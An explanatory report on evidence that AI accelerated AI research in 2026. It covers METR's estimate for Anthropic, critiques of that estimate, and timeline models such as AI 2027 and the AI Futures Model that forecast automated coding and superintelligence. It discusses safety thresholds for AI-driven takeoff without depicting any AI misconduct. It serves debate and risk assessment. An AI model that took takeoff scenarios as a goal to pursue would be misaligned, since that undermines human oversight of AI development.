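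The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide. The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to a forecast of the whole industry, unless Anthropic is just the first to benefit from automation.

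METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some employees estimated speedups of up to 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight. AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task on its own.

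Whether AI caused the acceleration matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which has two conditions:

- Overall progress is going, or will soon go, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to automated research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

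Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

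METR's study is the best evidence so far that AI sped up AI progress in 2026. It is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the public figures are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The study also covers well-defined tasks, where automated research should help first.

### Naam's comparison with AI 2027

Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time with what OpenAI and Google report about agents working inside their companies. The scenario *AI 2027* implies tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 114 times as long as Google's.

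Naam also used ECI scores to estimate METR's 80% horizon, and got 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than it would have under the scenario or the METR trend.

Companies' internal tasks are very different from METR's, which have clear instructions and a known solution. Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure of raw ability, though it is useful for judging how much work researchers can hand over without checking it closely.

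A model can also be far behind a forecast in task length while improving as quickly as the forecast predicted, so the gap does not show that progress is slow. If task lengths grew tenfold a year, a 111-fold gap would be a delay of about two years. The slow growth at OpenAI is stronger evidence for Naam's view, but it covers only four months, during which researchers may have delegated harder tasks.

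Mowshowitz reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Naam, reading METR's doubling as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz compares the scenario with the speed of research at Anthropic, while Naam compares it with the tasks that agents finish at OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less. Another objection to Naam's argument is that Anthropic may be far ahead. If both are right, AI can speed up research considerably while finishing few long tasks reliably, because people step in to help.

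### What each side assumes about progress without AI

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources. This fits the record up to 2025 well, since the ECI rose linearly while staff, chips and spending multiplied. A skeptic can explain all of that progress without assuming that AI contributed to it.

That explanation assumes that the extra resources would have been enough by themselves. Naam suggests that companies may instead need better AI just to maintain the pace, in which case the straight line is a sign that AI was helping. A forecaster who extrapolates the line has already counted that help, as with earlier research tools.

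People who see an acceleration in 2026 have to assume that Anthropic's progress would otherwise have continued at roughly its old pace. The answer changes a lot with this assumption:

- If progress would have slowed by a quarter without AI, a measured acceleration of 1.9 means that AI made progress about 2.5 times as fast.
- If reinforcement learning and other human-led advances would have raised the pace 1.4-fold anyway, AI made progress only about 1.36 times as fast.

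Nobody can observe how AI progress would have gone without AI's help. METR's guess of 80% is a judgment about this by people who saw far more evidence than they could publish.

### Figures that would separate the two readings

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could share without great difficulty. The most useful for this question is the training compute of each model released since 2024. If Anthropic's score used to rise 13.6 points a year and now rises 1.9 times as fast, then on the same calibration as before, effective compute growth has gone from about 8-fold a year to about 53-fold. Algorithmic progress would then have risen from 1.8-fold a year to about 12-fold if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, but only to about 2.7-fold if training compute grew 20-fold in the past year.

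They also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produced. Even an accurate count could overstate how much AI sped up progress, since people might have made some of the same advances a little later. If AI produced 30% of a year's advances and people would have made none of them that year, AI made progress 1.43 times as fast. If people would have made half of them that year, AI made progress only 1.18 times as fast.

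Other items on the list would show how much of the growth in research came from ordinary inputs. They include separate counts of researchers and engineers, and spending on experiments and on running AI agents. There is almost no public data on the cost of running agents for research.

The companies have reasons not to publish such figures. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam calls this secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and praises OpenAI for releasing more.

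A randomized trial would avoid having to guess how progress would have gone without AI. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each group improved the company's algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues want such a trial to measure how much each gain in a model's ability adds to researchers' productivity. The company would lose time on the slower teams, and METR's trials suggest that many researchers would refuse to take part if it meant working with weaker tools.

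## How far short-timeline forecasts rest on a research speedup

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before changed some forecasts within a week. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, and named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

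Some forecasters model a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, so better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Others take the trend in how much AI helps with coding and extend it to the point where companies no longer need human programmers. Someone who thinks a shortage of chips will keep research slow should reject the feedback loop but can accept the extended trend, since AI could keep getting more helpful with coding while research goes no faster.

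### From Davidson's model to *AI 2027*

In 2023, Tom Davidson built an influential early model of how AI could speed up its own development for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It starts with a guess at how much effective training compute AI would need to do every cognitive task, and a lower figure for doing 20% of them. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and algorithm research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's central estimate was that the takeoff, from 20% to 100% of tasks, would last about three years. In this model, the speedup mostly affects the length of the takeoff, while the date of full automation depends heavily on the guess about compute.

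*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story based on a similar feedback loop. In the story, as co-author Eli Lifland summarizes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, is close to automating all coding by early 2027, and is superintelligent about a year later. The group's takeoff forecast assumed that AI able to do all coding would make progress five times as fast, and that AI better than the best human researchers would make it 25 times as fast.

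The team chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped by comparing the old most likely year with a newer model's central prediction.

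In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast gave this curve substantial weight. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take 50 months, so the time horizon reaches infinity by then whatever its starting value. Suppose coding is automated at a time horizon of one working month. A model that starts at one hour gets there in 27 months, and a model that starts at one second needs only 16 months more. If every doubling took five months, the lower start would add 59 months.

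titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that the forecast gave little justification for how it phased in the research speedup before coding was automated. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. The short dates therefore rested on two separate accelerations, and the shrinking doubling time would have produced an early date even without any research speedup.

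### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced these forecasts with a single model, which it presented in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It works as a loop:

1. Larger training runs and better algorithms raise effective compute, and AI takes over more coding tasks.
2. Coding labor from people and AI, together with experimental compute, determines how many experiments a company can run.
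3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The results improve the algorithms, which leads back to step 1.

The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, the gains come mostly from AI's research taste, which surpasses that of the best human researchers and drives the takeoff to superintelligence. The forecasters therefore have to guess how fast taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much more the best human researcher gets out of an experiment than the median researcher does. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of that ratio from 3.7 to 4 after early results from the taste test that became *TasteVal*.

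The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did. The AI Futures Project attributed this in significant part to assuming a smaller research speedup before that point, though other changes also contributed. This is the clearest published sign of how much the original forecast depended on that speedup.

The model still allows the time horizon to grow ever faster, which titotal had criticized. In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing the parameter controlling this could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Most disagreements about the research speedup would shift the date far less.

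### A simpler model, with the speedup switched off

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't use time horizons or treat taste separately, and it never allows AI to automate quite all of the work. Its main equation extends the one Charles Jones introduced:

*Ṡ* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *S* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ṡ* is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers and *C* is computing power. The share of research tasks that AI can do is *f*. People work only on the rest, so when *f* is 99%, they finish 100 times as fast as if they did every task. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labor and computing power matter, and *β* sets how fast ideas get harder to find. As effective compute rises, *f* follows an S-shaped curve toward 100%.

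Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, and that algorithmic efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. The median result is 99% automation in late 2032. That date is most sensitive to two parameters. The first is *β*, and a value of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, delays the date to 2034. The second is how much effective compute has to grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%, which Kwa guesses is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. 99% automation would come after 2036 only if both were high.

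The relative weight of labor and computing power matters much less, because both grow quickly. With every parameter at the middle of its range, 99% automation arrives around the start of 2033 in the equations. If AI's contribution to research stays at its January 2026 level, it arrives about nine months later, in autumn 2033.

The difference is small because *α* is only about 0.2 at the middle of the range, so making researchers 100 times as fast raises research output only 2.6-fold. Most of the progress comes from computing power, which Kwa expects to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. A model that gave labor more weight would depend more on the speedup. But Kwa's model shows that someone can expect nearly complete automation in the early 2030s while expecting little from the speedup.

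### Extending coding uplift to a date

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred way of dating the Automated Coder. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of a programmer's speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *U* today and has to reach *V*, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*V* − 1)/(*U* − 1)) months

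Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table varies these inputs and counts from August 2026.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to the Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
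| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2 today | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2 today and doubling takes 10 months | 66 | February 2032 |

Mistakes about today's uplift matter less than the dispute over it might suggest. If AI adds half as much as estimated, the forecast is delayed by only one doubling, whereas a longer doubling time lengthens the whole wait. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is based on Anthropic's staff surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this means the part that AI adds doubled about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5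 months. Kokotajlo raised the figure to 5 partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

If staff exaggerate more as agents improve, the true doubling time is longer and the date is later. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, suggests the trend could slow because people cannot trust what AI produces, even as its technical skill keeps improving.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update questioned whether uplift can measure readiness to replace programmers, since a tool can make people enormously faster and still do nothing without them. By the bottleneck formula, an uplift of 20 means AI does at least 95% of the coding. If AI cannot do the rest, a company that fired its engineers would finish no software, while one that gave up AI would still produce a twentieth of its current output. The reply was that AI will take on more of the work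 gradually, so uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. That is reasonable while AI keeps taking over new kinds of work, but not if the last few percent of the work is fundamentally different from the rest.

This calculation holds the doubling time constant, so it doesn't need an accelerator. The full AI Futures Model includes one, and also shortens the doubling time as AI approaches doing all coding tasks. Another comment on the August update gives the full model's uplift-based result for Kokotajlo's estimates as a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. That median is about seven months earlier than the simple calculation's date, and the difference roughly measures the combined effect of the accelerator and the model's other refinements.

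### Whether the three methods are independent

The group also estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive from time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results.

In the revenue method, the forecasters note that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, but they expect it to grow five- to sevenfold. If it grew sixfold a year, a revenue threshold ten times higher would delay the forecast date by about 15 months.

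Forecasts based on time horizons also depend on judgment. In April Kokotajlo cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one. If the best model's horizon was 26.7 hours in September, as Naam reconstructs, and doubles every four months, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in October 2028. Starting from the 12 minutes that Naam takes from OpenAI's internal data, it gets there in early 2031. The threshold may need to be lower for real work than for METR's tidy tasks, but nobody has measured it for either.

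The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The methods share assumptions about how quickly effective compute will grow, and the same people chose the thresholds. All three also partly measure the success of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion in February 2026, and its usefulness raises both revenue and uplift. The group admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored parameters that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing the uplift parameters.

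Of the methods, revenue also has the least direct connection to research. Readers of the August update pointed out that a company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works alone, and that competition can hold revenue down while AI improves. Still, the revenue and time-horizon methods don't depend on estimates of how much AI helps researchers, so their agreement with the uplift method somewhat eases the specific worry that surveys exaggerate uplift.

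### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | Starting point |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New uplift and revenue methods |
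| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic |

The April revision moved both dates earlier by well over a year, and it had little to do with a research speedup. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to new time-horizon data, a shorter estimated doubling time, and how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. At four months per doubling, lowering the required time horizon from three years to one accounts for about six months of Kokotajlo's change. In November, by contrast, the speedup was the main evidence, and the new date was for a harder milestone than automated coding.

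In February, the group graded its old scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, it put the pace at 70% to 90% of the prediction, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario's team replied that AI company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. They also said part of the shortfall in uplift came from lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

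Lifland and colleagues reversed this assessment in their November update. They estimate from METR's report that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution probably did grow rapidly in 2026, but the two comparisons also use different evidence. The earlier grades relied on the group's own estimates of uplift, while the new one relies on a single study of one company, and most of that study's key evidence is secret.

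### How much the November forecast depends on the speedup

The old model had given less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's bullish parameters, that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The group responded by running the model many times and keeping only the runs that matched this speedup. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs is February 2027. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

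| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | How it treats the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 | Grows as AI automates more research |
| Extending the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 | Stays at today's level |
| Extending the rise in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 | Is itself the trend |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speedup |
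| Extending staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Leaves out further speedup |

The taste method is the closest thing to a published run without the accelerator. It gives a date five to seven months later than the full model, but not all of that gap is due to the accelerator, because the matching runs also usually start with better research taste.

However, today's pace already includes AI's help. If the taste method is right that the milestone is eight to ten months away at the current pace, the same progress without the 1.7-fold speedup would take about 14 to 17 months and end between January and April 2028. On these assumptions, all of AI's help from now on brings the date forward by about a year. The strongest reason for expecting the milestone soon is therefore how close the group thinks AI already is, which it estimates partly from tests of taste on verifiable tasks.

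Keeping only the matching runs also treats the 1.7 as exact. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of a rise to 1.3, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast. A forecaster who had thought a large speedup very unlikely should move only partway toward it on uncertain evidence. If the earlier chance was 4%, and METR's findings are five times as likely if the speedup is large as if it is small, the chance rises to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues also weighed other evidence, and they call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary.

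The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. This forecast depends much more on the research speedup, because it requires AI to go from automating research to automating everything within months. Cotra similarly calculates that if the speedup keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

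### A skeptic's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. Tadepalli mainly argues that METR studied progress toward automating AI research, not whether automated research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in every other field. People with long timelines usually doubt that it would, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds on this point.

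Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. That would leave about a 1.5-fold speedup, out of METR's 1.9-fold, to explain. Tadepalli thinks such an increase in experimental compute is very likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

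Another problem is how much AI would need to have sped up researchers to cause the acceleration. Tadepalli had earlier explained METR's result by supposing that AI made researchers seven times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, this implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply people work only about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

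The 1.3 is lower than the 1.67 that the same 40% implies for headcount because adding researchers helps less than speeding them up by the same factor. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which a researcher who works seven times as fast contributes as much as 49 ordinary ones, so 1.67 times the headcount is equivalent to a speedup of about 1.3, the square root of 1.67. But OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out the help they were already getting from AI. Anthropic's researchers may also gain more than OpenAI's.

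Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind has largely caught up on public benchmarks, although its internal models had seemed weaker than its rivals'. Catching up should have been hard if better internal AI determined the pace of research. But DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders knew, or it may have caught up because it had a lot of computing power.

If Tadepalli is right about the cause, extrapolating today's pace to mid-2027 still gives the same result, because the extrapolation doesn't depend on what produced the pace. But the reason to expect the pace to hold or rise would change. AI's help could compound, whereas a company can keep experimental compute growing above its old trend only while it can buy more chips or take them from other uses.

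### Forecasts that assume nothing slows progress down

Since August, all the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention or deliberate pause. Before then, the group's published materials implied that its forecasts allowed for such delays, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none.

To estimate when a milestone will happen, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the overall chance is 35%. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would delay the milestones they forecast.

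The model can also omit technical delays. Until August, it assumed that a company could use each algorithmic improvement immediately, without first training a new AI model. Correcting this slowed the takeoff somewhat. Halstead suspected that the model still missed other such steps, and added a 25% chance that the takeoff from automated coding to AI better than top experts takes at least six months. But he also capped the length of some simulated takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

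### Short timelines without a research speedup

Some arguments for short timelines leave out AI's effect on research. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's original reason for expecting powerful AI around 2027 was that models already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train them on those. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but agents still fail at open-ended projects, which suggests that training on long tasks is not enough.

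Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AI able to match people at most work had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. His case rested on four sources of progress: initial training on text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power when they answer, and better software around them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that all four have kept working so far, and that progress exceeded even the figures he gave for a continuation of the trend. Forecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

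These results favor forecasters who extended trends over those who expected trends to break, but they don't show that AI research sped itself up. Reasoning models brought faster progress before coding agents could have helped much. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was among the most aggressive from any company, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged it unlikely to come true.

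Arguments from trends depend on money, chips and data continuing to grow. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Kwa defines a wall as growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, nobody finding a better basic design, and companies running out of useful ways to spend more. Someone who expects AI research to stay mostly human for decades therefore has to argue that at least one of these obstacles will occur and that the feedback loop is weak.
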